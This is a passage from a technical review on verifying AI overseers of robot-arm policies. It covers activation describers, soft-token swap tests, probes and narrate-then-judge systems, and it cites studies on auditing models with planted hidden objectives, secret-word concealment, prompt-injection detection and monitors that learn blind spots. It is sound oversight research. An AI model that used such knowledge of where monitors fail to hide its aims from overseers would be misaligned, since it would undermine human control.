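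Šekrst and Geld accept these results but note that the evidence comes from the steering, not the reconstruction score. They add that the edited state might represent the instructions in the prompt rather than a belief about rewards. Both points seem right, but the autoencoder makes the steering test much easier because it supplies a specific hypothesis in words and turns the edited words into a vector. Šekrst and Geld recommend the same test. If editing an explanatory clause leaves the reconstruction unchanged, they would mark the clause as unverified. If the reconstruction changes, they would steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour changes as the clause predicts.

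For many decisions, an overseer only needs to identify the state. If it learns that the gripper will close on the middle of the bag, it can stop the arm without knowing why the gripper would do that. An explanation matters more when an engineer has to repair the policy, or when someone suspects that the policy has a hidden aim.

Šekrst and Geld think that descriptions of hidden aims are the hardest to verify, because nobody has a record of the true aim to compare them with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly got around this by testing a model with a concealed objective that researchers had planted. An auditing agent that could read the descriptions found the root cause without access to the training data, which agents using other tools had not reliably done. But the describer began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had also learned about the planted objective. A robot controller's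 describer could not learn about the controller's aims in this way.

### Which positions to read

A describer can omit something because the engineer gave it the wrong activation. Torrielli and colleagues produced 4.7 million descriptions, one for every token position in transcripts from four datasets, and had a judge model mark whether each was about the threat an auditor would look for. On three of the datasets, the judge marked only 1% to 30% of the descriptions as relevant. One dataset contained prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to redirect the model. Positions inside the hidden instruction were 13 to 66 times as likely to give a relevant description as positions outside it.

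Torrielli and colleagues then trained a simple program to choose positions from the layout of the conversation, such as who is speaking and where each turn ends, without using the activations. On three datasets, reading only the 5% of positions it chose turned up a relevant description at least 95.8% as often as reading all of them. On the fourth, which contained lies spread over whole conversations, the figure was 81%.

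The advice to trust claims that recur is harder to follow with a small budget. When Torrielli and colleagues required three relevant descriptions instead of one, the success rate fell from over 99% to 79% for prompt injections and from 96% to 57% for secret words. The judge also checked only for relevance, so a false description could count as a success.

Covering a long transcript takes less compute if activations are averaged over several positions, but Bazzani and Mossing found that the right number of positions depends on the information. Averaging over more positions made it harder to find a secret word, which mostly showed up at the start of the model's turn, but easier to detect that a model had invented a fact, as long as the average stayed within the invented passage. The layer also mattered, since for six of the secret-word models the describer found the word more reliably in an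 early layer than in the one it had trained on.

A robot run is divided into stages rather than speakers or turns. The plan to take the bag by the middle might be present throughout the descent, and averaging over the descent would then help. A sign that the bag is slipping could last for only one planning step. If a description of one activation doesn't mention a middle grasp, the overseer shouldn't treat that as proof that the arm will use the edge.

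### Checking the descriptions of the chips

The engineer can start with 100 recorded runs that the describer hasn't trained on, half of them edge grasps and half middle grasps. The describer writes a description of the activation at the same moment in each run, such as one planning step before the gripper closes. Someone who sees only the description then answers a fixed list of questions. For the grasp, the possible answers are "edge", "middle" and "not stated". The engineer compares the answers with what the arm did and with what the policy planned, because the gripper can slip and land somewhere the policy didn't intend.

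Suppose the descriptions state the grasp in 80 of 100 runs and are right in 72. The error rate is 10% of the claims, and the omission rate is 20% of the runs. Another describer might state the grasp in only 50 runs and be right every time. It would look better if the engineer counted only errors, even though it gives the overseer the correct grasp in 50 runs instead of 72. The engineer also needs to count omissions separately for each grasp. If the first describer's 20 omissions were all middle grasps, it could warn the overseer about at most 30 of the 50 that matter.

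The input-only baseline should train on the same runs and answer the same questions. If it gets 70 of the 100 grasps right and the original describer got 72, the activations have added almost nothing to the total. There can still be a difference on particular runs, so the engineer should look at those in which the arm did something unusual given the camera image.

The next step is to edit the text, which requires a reconstructor. A narrator that learned from human descriptions has none, but the engineer can train one on its narrations. Changing "middle" to "edge" should change the reconstruction in the same way that real edge grasps differ from real middle grasps. In the two-number example, a reconstruction of (3, 1) should become (3, −1), with the height unchanged. Replacing "middle" with "centre" should leave the reconstruction almost unchanged. If it changes a lot, the reconstructor is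 relying on the particular word and not just its meaning.

If the edit passes, the engineer can add the reconstructed difference to the policy's activation in a simulator and see whether the gripper moves to the edge of the bag. If it does, the policy probably uses that part of its state to choose the grasp. If it doesn't, that part of the state may correlate with the choice without causing it, or the reconstruction may be too inaccurate to change the policy's behavior.

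## Checking what the soft tokens carry and whether they are used

A person can compare a written description of the arm's state with a video of the arm, but can't do the same with 32 soft tokens. Most checks on soft tokens therefore involve changing the vectors and recording how the overseer's answers change. An engineer first needs to find out whether the overseer uses the soft tokens at all, then what information they have lost and whether any method can put them into words.

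### A system that gained almost nothing from soft tokens

Azevedo and Loures (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Relational Transformer Embeddings?*, gave a language model soft tokens representing entries in relational databases, which store information across several linked tables. The ten tasks were yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a racing driver would fail to finish. A frozen encoder, the Relational Transformer, turned each entry and its linked rows into 256 vectors. An adapter made one soft token from each vector and passed them all to the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B.

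The score was AUROC, the chance (in percent) that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 50. With training and testing on the same task, the encoder alone averaged 71.9, while three versions of the combined system averaged 48.3, 50.7 and 51.1. The encoder had found useful information, but almost none of it reached the language model's answers. The version scoring 48.3 had only learned to describe database entries, so its low score is unsurprising, but the other two had trained on the predictions themselves.

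Changing only the text around the soft tokens had a large effect on the training reward. One layout put the soft tokens in an unbroken block, while the other used JSON, a common data format, which placed field names and punctuation between them. Switching to JSON raised the reward by 0.63 on the driver task, from 0.07 to about 0.7, and by 0.36 on a task about clinical trials. Azevedo and Loures take this as a sign that the language model relied heavily on the text, since the layout should matter little to a model that can use the soft tokens.

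The suspicion is reasonable, but the reward could have risen for other reasons. On the driver task, only 28% of answers had the required format with the block layout, compared with nearly all with JSON, and a badly formatted answer is unlikely to earn the reward for a correct prediction. The field names may also have helped the model interpret the soft tokens. Keeping the field names and blanking out the vectors would show how much of the reward came from the text.

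The database study by Azevedo and Loures is small. Each result comes from a single random seed, reinforcement learning used 100 examples per task, and they tried only one language model. Harini and colleagues, whose soft tokens helped a lot, trained their chess system on hundreds of times as many examples, and they first trained its adapter on its own. Azevedo and Loures trained their adapter together with a small set of extra weights in the language model from the start. Their warm-up used 7,869 written descriptions of database entries, and skipping it made almost no difference on single tasks.

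The chess prompt also contained the engine's preferred moves in words, so the language model could earn some reward before it learned to use the soft tokens. The language model's size is a less likely cause, because soft tokens also helped a chess system with 4 billion parameters. With a few hundred recorded runs, an overseer for the bag of chips would be much closer to the database study than to the chess study. It could easily ignore its soft tokens, so the engineer should test for that.

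### Removing, shuffling and swapping

The tests need only recorded runs, so the arm doesn't have to move. The engineer keeps the rest of the prompt unchanged and collects several answers per run if the overseer samples its output.

1. Remove the soft tokens by replacing each one with the average soft token for its place in the prompt.
2. Shuffle them by giving each run the soft tokens of another run, chosen at random.
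3. Swap them between two runs that differ in one known fact, such as the kind of grasp.
4. Train a second overseer on the same runs without ever giving it the soft tokens, and compare its accuracy with the first one's.

Deleting the soft tokens is a poor way to run the removal test, because it shifts the text after them and gives the language model a prompt unlike any in its training. Replacing them with zeros has a similar problem. Replacing them with their average is probably less disruptive, but the average may also be unlike any real soft token. Shuffling avoids this problem because each run gets real soft tokens from another run. If the overseer is as accurate with shuffled soft tokens as with the right ones, it isn't using what they contain.

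The second overseer, trained without soft tokens, is necessary because removal alone can exaggerate what the tokens add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first overseer is right 90% of the time and falls to 55% when the engineer removes its soft tokens, while the second reaches 88%. The first depends heavily on its soft tokens, but they add only two points because the text contains nearly the same information. The chess study also used its shuffled tokens during training, so that control doesn't show how an already trained overseer reacts to wrong ones.

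In the chess system, the language model decides when to query the engine, and reinforcement learning shapes that decision too. With such an overseer, the engineer should also count the queries. If the overseer has stopped querying the arm's state, a shuffle test would not change its output, because it never receives soft tokens.

### A swap test on the chips

The numbers in this example are invented. The overseer receives the instruction not to crush the chips, a short written summary of the arm's plan, and soft tokens. The engineer picks 50 pairs of recorded runs. In each pair, the bag lies in the same place, but the arm grips it by the middle in one run and by the edge in the other. The overseer judges every combination of summary and soft tokens, and the engineer counts how often it stops the arm.

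| | Soft tokens from the middle grasp | Soft tokens from the edge grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the middle grasp | 44 of 50 stopped | 29 of 50 stopped |
| Summary of the edge grasp | 21 of 50 stopped | 6 of 50 stopped |

When the summary and the soft tokens match, the overseer stops 44 of the 50 middle grasps and lets 44 of the 50 edge grasps through, so it is right 88% of the time. Swapping only the soft tokens changes the number of stops by 15 out of 50, or 30 percentage points, in both rows. Swapping only the summary changes it by 23 out of 50, or 46 points.

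The overseer uses the soft tokens, but it depends more on the summary. If the program that writes the summary gets the bag's position wrong and reports a middle grasp as an edge grasp, the overseer would let 29 of 50 middle grasps through, even though the soft tokens would still be correct. The 88% accuracy on ordinary runs does not reveal this problem.

A verdict might also change just because the soft tokens came from a different run. The engineer can test for this by swapping soft tokens between two middle grasps with the bag in the same place. The number of stops should stay close to 44.

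Repeating the whole test with the instruction to hold the bag as securely as possible would also check whether the overseer compares the grasp with the instruction. If it does, soft tokens from a middle grasp should now make it stop the arm less often. If they still cause more stops, they are working as a general alarm, and a simple classifier would do the same job.

### What adapters distort

An overseer may use its soft tokens and still go wrong because the adapter has lost something. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, studied the adapters of three vision-language models. For each image, they found the $k$ images with the most similar vectors before the adapter and again after it. The overlap is

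$$R = \frac{|N_{\text{before}} \cap N_{\text{after}}|}{k}$$

where the two $N$s are the sets of neighbours. For two of the models, LLaVA and Idefics2, the overlap was around 50%. For Qwen2.5-VL it was only about 10%.

An adapter can change an activation's nearest neighbours without losing information. Suppose again that an arm's activations have two numbers, 3 or −3 for the height and 1 or −1 for the grasp. The nearest neighbour of (3, 1) is (3, −1), which has the same height but the other grasp. If the adapter multiplies the second number by 10, the activation becomes (3, 10), and its nearest neighbour is (−3, 10), which has the same grasp but the other height. The overlap between the old and new neighbours is zero, although the adapter has lost nothing and has made the grasp easier to read.

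Something similar may have happened in Qwen2.5-VL. Li and colleagues used the vectors to search for photographs of the same species of bird. With Qwen2.5-VL, the share of searches that found a match among the first five results rose from 11.7% before the adapter to 26.4% after it. The share fell from 21.8% to 17.2% for LLaVA and from 30.8% to 25.3% for Idefics2. (They describe the fall for LLaVA as 41.4%, but these figures give 21%.) To learn more than the overlap shows, an engineer could run the same kind of search on recorded grasps and check, before and after the adapter, whether a run's nearest neighbours have the same grasp as that run.

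Li and colleagues also trained networks to rebuild the original image vectors from the adapter's output. The rebuilding error can show where in an image information was lost. When LLaVA misread the fifth number in a photograph, the patches showing that number were among the ten with the largest error. Across many images, though, the error correlated only weakly with caption quality, at about −0.1 for LLaVA and −0.2 for Idefics2, and there was no correlation for Qwen2.5-VL.

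A low error shows that most of the variation survived, but a high error may only show that the rebuilding network was inadequate. With the same LLaVA vectors from one set of photographs, a simple network had an error of 0.05 and a larger transformer had an error of 0.24. For Qwen2.5-VL, the error was about 1.07. Because Li and colleagues had standardised the vectors, guessing the average every time would probably have done about as well. Yet the adapter's output was much better for finding birds than its input, so the high error probably doesn't mean that the adapter destroyed nearly everything. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the adapter's losses from the rebuilding network's errors.

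### Concepts that a reader learns to skip

Information can also pass through the adapter intact but never appear in an answer. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found this in language models that answer questions about another model's activations. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without writing it. They then trained one reader on each copy's activations and another on the original model's, and asked the readers to name the secret words.

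When the copies gave hints freely, the reader trained on the original model named the secret word in 94% of cases. Readers trained on a copy with a different secret word named it in 71% of cases. Readers trained on a copy with the same secret word named it in only 35%, although one would expect them to do best. When the copies had learned to refuse questions about the secret, all the readers did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

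The blind spot was specific to a particular word. Bersia and Gaintseva also made a model with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon". The reader trained on the "leaf" copy gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" reader did the reverse. A linear probe on a late layer could identify the missing word far more often than chance, so the word was still present inside the readers. When they undid a reader's training in layers 18 to 23 only, the probability of the correct word rose.

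They don't identify the exact cause. A likely cause is that the secret word left a trace in nearly every activation the reader trained on, while the training questions were about other things, so ignoring the trace would have improved the training score. The experiment used one model family, five planted words, and vectors inserted at layer 18 instead of at the input, so the effect may be weaker or absent in other systems.

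If it does carry over, it would affect exactly the faults that a policy always has. If the arm's policy grips every object slightly too hard, for example, every recorded run contains this habit, and an overseer trained on those runs could learn to ignore it. Swapping soft tokens between two runs wouldn't expose the problem, because both sets would contain the habit. A better test would train a second reader on another version of the policy, perhaps an earlier one without the habit, and check whether it reports anything the first reader doesn't.

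### Finding where a fact disappears

When an overseer lets a middle grasp through, linear probes can help show whether the error came from the policy, the adapter or the language model. The engineer trains one probe to identify the grasp from the policy's activations, another from the soft tokens, and a third from the language model's middle layers.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probes are right in 96%, 94% and 91% of test runs, but the overseer names the correct grasp in only 60%. The grasp is then still available inside the language model, and the engineer should work on how the language model learns to answer. If the probe on the soft tokens were right in only 60% of runs, the engineer should retrain the adapter first. Low probe accuracy on the policy's own activations suggests that the policy doesn't represent the grasp, or doesn't represent it in a form that a linear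 formula can extract.

A probe can succeed for the wrong reason. Bersia and Gaintseva warn that their probes on the secret-keeping models may have identified the individual copies instead of the secret words, because examples from the same copies appeared in both the training and the test data. In robot data, two consecutive steps of a run are nearly identical, so the test set should consist of whole runs that the probe wasn't trained on. Even a sound probe shows only that the soft tokens carry information about the grasp, and a swap test is needed to show that the overseer's verdict depends on it.

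### Looking up the nearest word

Reading a soft token by looking up the word with the most similar embedding often produces nonsense. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) gives the example of four soft tokens that make a language model answer concisely. Their closest matches were "London" and words from Bengali, Chinese and Korean, all with a similarity of only about 0.09, where 1 is a perfect match.

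The words nearest to a set of soft tokens may be more dangerous when they make sense than when they are nonsense. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained soft tokens for GPT-2 on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They also trained each token to stay close to a word from an unrelated text. On four of the five tasks, the nearest words reproduced at least 94% of the chosen text on average, and on the fifth 86%. Accuracy fell by about 2% or less. Someone who looked up the nearest words could therefore read instructions for a different task, or even for the opposite one.

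This is possible because a huge number of vectors have the same nearest word, and the lookup discards the differences between them. A soft token for the arm could have "edge" as its nearest word and still lead the overseer to conclude that the grasp is in the middle. Khashabi and colleagues produced the mismatch on purpose, and an ordinary adapter isn't trained to do that. But the effect was stronger in larger models, so an engineer can't expect a larger model to remove it.

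Text that looks meaningless can also have a precise effect. In *Task Reconstruction and Extrapolation for π0 using Text Latent*, Li (2025) averaged the hidden activations of π0, a vision-language-action policy for robots, over demonstrations of a task. Li then looked up the nearest word for each average and gave the policy the resulting string as its instruction. The strings were mostly odd symbols and fragments of code. In three sets of simulated tasks, the policy still succeeded about 70% of the time, compared with 11% to 28% when Li masked or blanked out the instruction.

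The results behind that average range from 19% to 98%, depending on the tasks and the layer the activations came from. Many of the published strings also keep a word that hints at the task, such as "stove" or "wooden", so a person who knew the tasks could sometimes have guessed the right one. But continuous inputs in general can influence a model in ways that no readable record shows.

Even an ordinary word may not mean what a reader assumes. Li found that for π0, "cream cheese" meant something like "the object in the place where the cream cheese was during training". The policy went to that place and picked up whatever was there. When Li moved the target objects somewhere new, the policy failed every time. If the cream cheese had been moved, an overseer that read "cream cheese" from this policy's activations would be wrong about which object the policy was reaching for.

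### Comparing soft tokens with words in context

A word's embedding is the same in every sentence. As the word passes through the language model's layers, its vector changes to reflect the words before it, so "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks" has a different vector there than "clocks" in a sentence about a shop. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared soft tokens with these later vectors. They ran about 3 million image captions through a language model, stored the words' vectors at eight layers, and listed the five closest matches for each soft token.

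GPT-5 judged the results. It received the image with the relevant patch marked and counted a soft token as interpretable if at least one of the five matches fitted. Averaged over the language model's layers, including the input, 68% of soft tokens passed across 15 vision-language models, compared with 32% for the nearest word embeddings and 24% for a lookup in the model's output vocabulary. Soft tokens at the input were often closest to vectors from layer 8 or 16, which helps explain why comparing them with plain word embeddings works so badly.

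The method also worked with DINOv2, an image encoder trained only on images, which is encouraging for policies that don't work in language. But each soft token in these experiments came from a particular part of an image, so the judge could compare the token with that part. The chess adapter spreads a single vector over 32 soft tokens, and it isn't obvious which part of the board each one should match.

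The 68% figure may be too high, because the judge also accepted words for things elsewhere in the image. Two of the larger models reached only 33% to 35%. The method is also limited to words from its collection of sentences, and photo captions rarely mention how far a gripper is from the edge of a bag. An engineer could add sentences about grasps and distances. The collection might not need to be large, since 1% of the captions gave 67% in a smaller test, compared with 72% for all of them.

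Krojer and colleagues did not study whether a soft token's reading predicts how the token affects the model's answers. The reading is still a measure of similarity, so the warning about nearest words applies here too. To test a reading, the engineer can replace a soft token whose closest match is "edge" with one whose closest match is "middle" and check whether the overseer's answer changes accordingly.

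### Asking the language model

Another approach is to ask the language model what its soft tokens mean. In *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, this worked poorly at first. The model gave descriptions such as "Rewrite" for the soft tokens for concise answers. It wrote all its descriptions in Spanish when asked about soft tokens that made it answer in Spanish, so the soft tokens were also affecting the descriptions.

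The descriptions improved when training placed the soft tokens inside short sentences, such as "Be ___." or "You should ___." The model then described the first set as "Be concise." and the second as "Please respond in Spanish." For the third target, a dark literary style, the answers included "Emulate J.G. Ballard", which fits, but also the names of people who don't seem to exist. This is preliminary evidence from three targets and one 4-billion-parameter model.

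The engineer could train the arm's adapter inside sentences such as "The arm is about to ___." The overseer might then describe the adapter's soft tokens more accurately, but the engineer would still have to test its descriptions for errors and omissions, like any other text.

### Storing the vectors for later

An engineer can store the soft tokens even without being able to read them. In the largest chess system, one set takes about 330 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. The activations it is computed from take only 2 kilobytes, so the engineer can store those instead and recompute the soft tokens later, as long as they keep the same version of the adapter. For 1,000 grasps with ten sets each, this takes 20 megabytes instead of 3.3 gigabytes. The record also needs to include the full prompt, the version of the language model, the random seed and the answer.

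With the stored vectors, an investigator can rerun and test a decision, which a log of only the text and the verdict doesn't allow. The vectors don't explain the decision by themselves. Suppose the overseer let a middle grasp through and the bag burst. The investigator can rerun the case to check that the verdict comes out the same, then swap in soft tokens from a similar grasp that the overseer stopped, or try a probe that nobody had thought of at the time.

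## Having the language model describe the state before it judges

An overseer can first describe in words what it reads from its soft tokens, then judge from that description. FOREWARN, a robot system by Wu and colleagues, works this way and is probably the closest experiment so far to an overseer choosing among a robot policy's plans.

The soft tokens in Wu and colleagues' method carry a world model's predictions rather than the policy's activations, so the results measure how well a language model can describe and judge predicted outcomes. The policy makes each plan by refining random noise over 16 steps, so it can produce six different plans from one camera image. For the language model to describe the policy's own state, an engineer would need to give it activations from those steps, which Wu and colleagues did not try.

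### From six plans to six sentences

Before the arm moves, the policy proposes 100 plans. A program groups plans with similar movements and averages each group, which leaves six candidates. For each candidate, the world model predicts 64 future states. Neighbouring states are nearly identical, so the program keeps only 16. One linear layer turns each remaining state into a soft token, so each candidate takes up 16 places in the prompt.

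The language model is Llama 3.2 Vision, with 11 billion parameters, and the world model replaces its usual image encoder. Wu and colleagues wrote the training narrations by hand and always included the detail that matters, such as which part of the cup the gripper holds. Training adjusted the linear layer and a small set of added weights, about 0.27% of the model's parameters. They did not train the model separately for the second query, in which it picks a plan from the narrations.

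The training narrations describe what the arm did in the recording, while the soft tokens show what the world model predicted. When the prediction is wrong, the narrator has to learn to write something that its input doesn't show. It could learn to correct the world model's recurring mistakes or to guess the usual outcome. In both cases, its narration forecasts what will happen and only loosely describes the predicted state.

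The narration also leaves out how likely the outcome is, because the system uses only the world model's most likely future. A plan that crushes the bag of chips three times in ten could get the same narration as one that never does. The narrator also receives a description of the task along with the soft tokens. An engineer might prefer to withhold the user's instruction at this stage, so that it can't bias the narration towards what the user wants.

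### How often the narrations are right

Wu and colleagues compared the narrations with their own descriptions of recorded runs that the narrator had not trained on. They give the number of runs as 50 in one place and 30 in another. The table shows the share of narrations that matched.

| What the narrator received | Cup | Bag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tokens from predicted states | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
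| Soft tokens from the states that really followed | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Current camera images and the plan as text | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Predicted states decoded into images (GPT-4o) | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Camera images of what really followed (GPT-4o) | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

The gap between 0.82 and 0.37 mainly shows that a world model helps, rather than that embeddings work better than text. The narrator that got the plan as text had no world model, so it had to predict what 64 rows of gripper positions would do to a bag, while the other narrator received the predicted result. The text narrator also trained with different settings, including a learning rate ten times lower.

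GPT-4o received the world model's predictions as decoded images rather than text, and it had no training on the task. It was right only about half the time even with real camera images, so much of the gap comes from the missing training. A clean test, which Wu and colleagues didn't include, would fine-tune the same language model on a written account of the predicted states, such as the predicted distance between the gripper and the edge of the bag at each step.

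The second row of the table shows that replacing the world model's predictions with what really happened raised narration accuracy by only five points for the cup and two for the bag of chips. Nearly a quarter of the bag narrations were still wrong. Those errors must come from the encoder, which shrinks each camera image to 64 by 64 pixels, or from the adapter and the language model. A better world model alone would therefore probably not help much with the bag, although Wu and colleagues say their system fails mainly because the world model predicts imprecisely.

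An engineer who repeats this measurement needs to score it carefully, because sentences about a handle grasp and a rim grasp share most of their words. Wu and colleagues found that two common measures of text similarity couldn't reliably tell such sentences apart. GPT-4o could roughly distinguish them, and the researchers also checked every match by hand.

### Narrating first or answering directly

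The central experiment compares this system with two that skip the narration. One is the fine-tuned language model, which lists the acceptable plans directly from the soft tokens. The other is a small classifier that labels each plan's predicted states as a success or a failure and never receives the instruction. Both then pick at random among the plans they accept. The robot carries out the chosen plan, and the trial counts as a success if the arm completes the task as the user wanted.

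Wu and colleagues tested each system with the instructions used in training and again with new ones that reverse the preference. In the new instructions, the cup's handle is covered in oil, so the arm should hold the rim, and the bag should be as secure as possible, so the arm should take the middle. In a third task, putting a fork in a bowl, the user wants the fork kept clean in the training instructions and held as firmly as possible in the new ones, which means gripping the tines.

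| | Cup | Bag | Fork | Cup, new | Bag, new | Fork, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Narrate, then choose | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Choose directly | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Classifier | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

With familiar instructions, the classifier did as well as the narrating system on all three tasks, and the direct language model did as well on the cup task. With new instructions, the narrating system's performance hardly changed. The direct model did no better than using no overseer, and the classifier did even worse because it kept choosing grasps the user no longer wanted.

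These rates come from few trials. Wu and colleagues state 20 per method, but every rate is a multiple of 0.1, and the error bars don't fit 20. The standard error of a success rate $p$ over $n$ trials is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a rate of 0.80 this gives 0.09 with 20 trials and 0.13 with 10. The reported value is 0.13, and the other reported values also fit 10 trials. The comparison on the new bag instruction is therefore probably seven successes against four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all three tasks, the totals are 21 of 30 against 10 of 30, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in a hundred times. The general pattern is therefore fairly solid, although the differences between individual tasks are not well supported.

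### The writing or the training

Wu and colleagues conclude that a language model struggles to reason directly about predicted states and needs them described in words. Their appendix gives another reason, that the direct systems had overfitted to the instruction they trained on. This would be unsurprising, because each task came with only one instruction in training. The acceptable grasp was therefore always the same, and the direct model could score well without using the instruction. The narrator's training sentences, by contrast, are true whatever the user wants.

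Another test in the appendix, in which the overseer accepts or rejects one plan at a time, favours this second explanation. The direct model judged about 85% of the cup plans correctly with the familiar instruction and about 15% with the new one. A model that couldn't interpret the soft tokens would be right about half the time in both cases. To score 15%, the direct model had to tell the grasps apart and apply the old standard to them, so it seems that it could interpret the soft tokens but ignored the new instruction.

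Two further experiments could separate the explanations. The first would train the direct model on several instructions and test it on another. This needs little new labelling, because an existing narration such as "takes the bag by the middle" already determines whether the plan suits each instruction. The second would take the model trained to narrate and ask it for a plan from the soft tokens without letting it write anything first. If either version matched the full system, the written step would add little accuracy, and its main benefit would be that people can read it. The chess system of Harini and colleagues suggests this is possible, since its language model learned to make good judgements with the soft tokens in its prompt.

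Describing the state first still has a practical advantage because it needs no examples of good and bad choices, so a user can change the standard without retraining the overseer. But the new instructions only reversed preferences among outcomes that the narrator had already learned to describe. Describing a bag that splits along its seam would require a sentence that no training example contained. The system did handle objects of other colours and sizes and a different table cover, with a small drop in performance.

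### Judging one plan and choosing among six

Accepting or rejecting single plans is closer to oversight than picking the best of six. Wu and colleagues tested this kind of judgment on 20 recorded runs per task. Their reported rates imply that the narrating overseer rejected 10 of 13 bad plans and 2 of 7 good ones when told to protect the chips, and 9 of 12 bad plans and 2 of 8 good ones when told to hold the bag securely. It applied both standards about equally well, but it accepted roughly a quarter of the bad plans and rejected roughly a quarter of the good ones. If bad plans were rare, most of the plans it rejected would therefore be good.

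Choosing among several plans has a different weakness. The fewer good plans there are, the larger the share of safe-looking plans that the narrator has described wrongly. Suppose the narrator is right about the grasp 75% of the time, and three of the six plans grasp the edge and three the middle. On average, the narrator describes 2.25 edge plans and 0.75 middle plans as "edge", so three quarters of the plans that look safe are safe. If only one of the six plans grasps the edge, the averages are 0.75 edge plans and 1.25 middle plans. Most of the plans that look safe would then crush the chips, even though the narrator is as accurate as before.

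If all six plans are bad, the system still has to choose one. Wu and colleagues list this as a limitation, since they assume that the policy has already produced a suitable plan.

### When to act, ask or learn

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses that assumption in the successor to this system, where the overseer can carry out a plan, ask the user a question, or call for a person to take over and teach the policy.

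Yuan and colleagues use the world model's decoder to turn the predicted states back into images, so their system needs no adapter or soft tokens. The language model Gemini 3 Flash then describes the images, using written rules and labelled example pictures in its prompt. GPT-4o did badly with decoded images in the earlier study. A newer model, the example pictures and an easier question (which of two bins the cup ends up in) probably all help. But Yuan and colleagues assume that the descriptions are correct and complete, so their results don't show how much each one helps.

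Their policy plans only a short stretch of movement at a time, too short for the outcomes to look different. The program therefore has the world model predict the image that results from each stretch, and the policy plans the next stretch from that image, until the end of the subtask. The program does this for ten samples, merges identical narrations, and adds the option "none of the above".

Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then gives each option a probability. When asked for these directly, it tended to be overconfident, so Yuan and colleagues split the question. The model lists what the user might mean, says how likely each meaning is, and rates the options separately for each meaning. A program combines the answers:

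$$P(y \mid \text{narrations}, L) = \sum_{\theta} P(y \mid \text{narrations}, \theta)\, P(\theta \mid L)$$

Here $L$ is the instruction, $\theta$ is a possible meaning, and $y$ is an option. Suppose the instruction is to pick up the bag "properly", and all the narrations mention the middle. The model might assign a probability of 0.6 to the user wanting intact chips and 0.4 to the user wanting a secure grip. If "none of the above" gets 0.9 under the first meaning and 0.05 under the second, its total probability is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.56$, which leaves 0.44 for the middle grasp. With a single question, the model could easily have given the middle grasp nearly all the probability, because it is the only grasp among the options.

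The overseer also needs a minimum probability for an option to count. Yuan and colleagues set this threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses cases with known answers. They collected 80 instructions, half of them ambiguous, and marked every correct option. For each instruction, they took the lowest probability the model had given to any correct option and subtracted it from 1. To cover 85% of cases, they set $\hat{q}$ to the 69th smallest of the 80 results. For a new instruction, the overseer keeps every option with a probability of at least $1 - \hat{q}$. If new cases resemble the 80, the kept options include all the correct ones at least 85% of the time.

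The overseer's action depends on which options it keeps. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can put a block in the back left or back right hole of a tabletop. The last column of the table assumes a threshold of 0.3.

| Instruction | Fails to insert | Back left | Back right | None of the above | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back left corner | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.05 | Act |
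| The side of my dominant hand | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.15 | Ask |
| Front left hole | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.87 | Learn |

When a person takes over, they steer the arm with a hand controller. A small extra network learns the difference between the person's movements and the policy's, and later adds it to half of the policy's samples. The other half stay unchanged so the robot keeps its old abilities.

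### What the successor achieved

On the cup task, Yuan and colleagues ran 20 trials with clear instructions and 20 with ambiguous ones. The policy alone succeeded 7 times in each set. An overseer that picked from the narrations, without calibrated probabilities or questions to the user, succeeded 16 times with clear instructions and 10 times with ambiguous ones. With calibrated probabilities and questions added, it succeeded 17 and 13 times, and after the policy had learned from a person's corrections, 18 and 16 times. Some of the gain on ambiguous instructions comes from the user's answers, which the simpler overseer never got.

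The number of trials in which the overseer carried out a wrong plan matters more for oversight than the success rate. On ambiguous instructions, this number fell from 8 to 2 with calibration and questions. It then rose to 4 after the policy had learned, because the overseer no longer called for help in any of those trials. These counts are very small, but they show that the success rate and the number of wrong actions can rise together.

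Yuan and colleagues blame the simpler overseer's failures on overconfidence. That explanation fits the cup task but not their simulated task, in which the robot puts a square nut on a peg with the nut's handle pointing left or right. There, the simpler overseer never succeeded on ambiguous instructions. It turned down a usable plan in 12 of 20 trials and carried out a wrong plan in 3. The calibrated version succeeded in 11 trials and carried out a wrong plan in 4, so calibration helped mostly by reducing excessive caution.

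Having the model reason in writing before it gave the probabilities didn't solve the problem, because it then found ambiguity nearly everywhere and asked about almost everything. Splitting the question by meaning worked better and kept human effort low. On the cup task, people controlled the arm for 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of the policy disagreed.

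The 85% guarantee covers only the step from the narrations to the verdict, so it doesn't protect an overseer from false narrations. The prompt instructs the model to assume that each outcome is "exactly as described". If a narration has "edge" when the arm will take the middle, the overseer can be confident in a wrong verdict even if it is well calibrated. An engineer could extend the guarantee by marking the options in the 80 cases according to what happens when the robot carries them out. False narrations would then lower the probabilities of the correct options, and the overseer would keep more options and ask more often. Marking options this way would be easy in a simulator but slow on a real arm, which can carry out only one plan from each starting position.

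### What the written step gives an auditor

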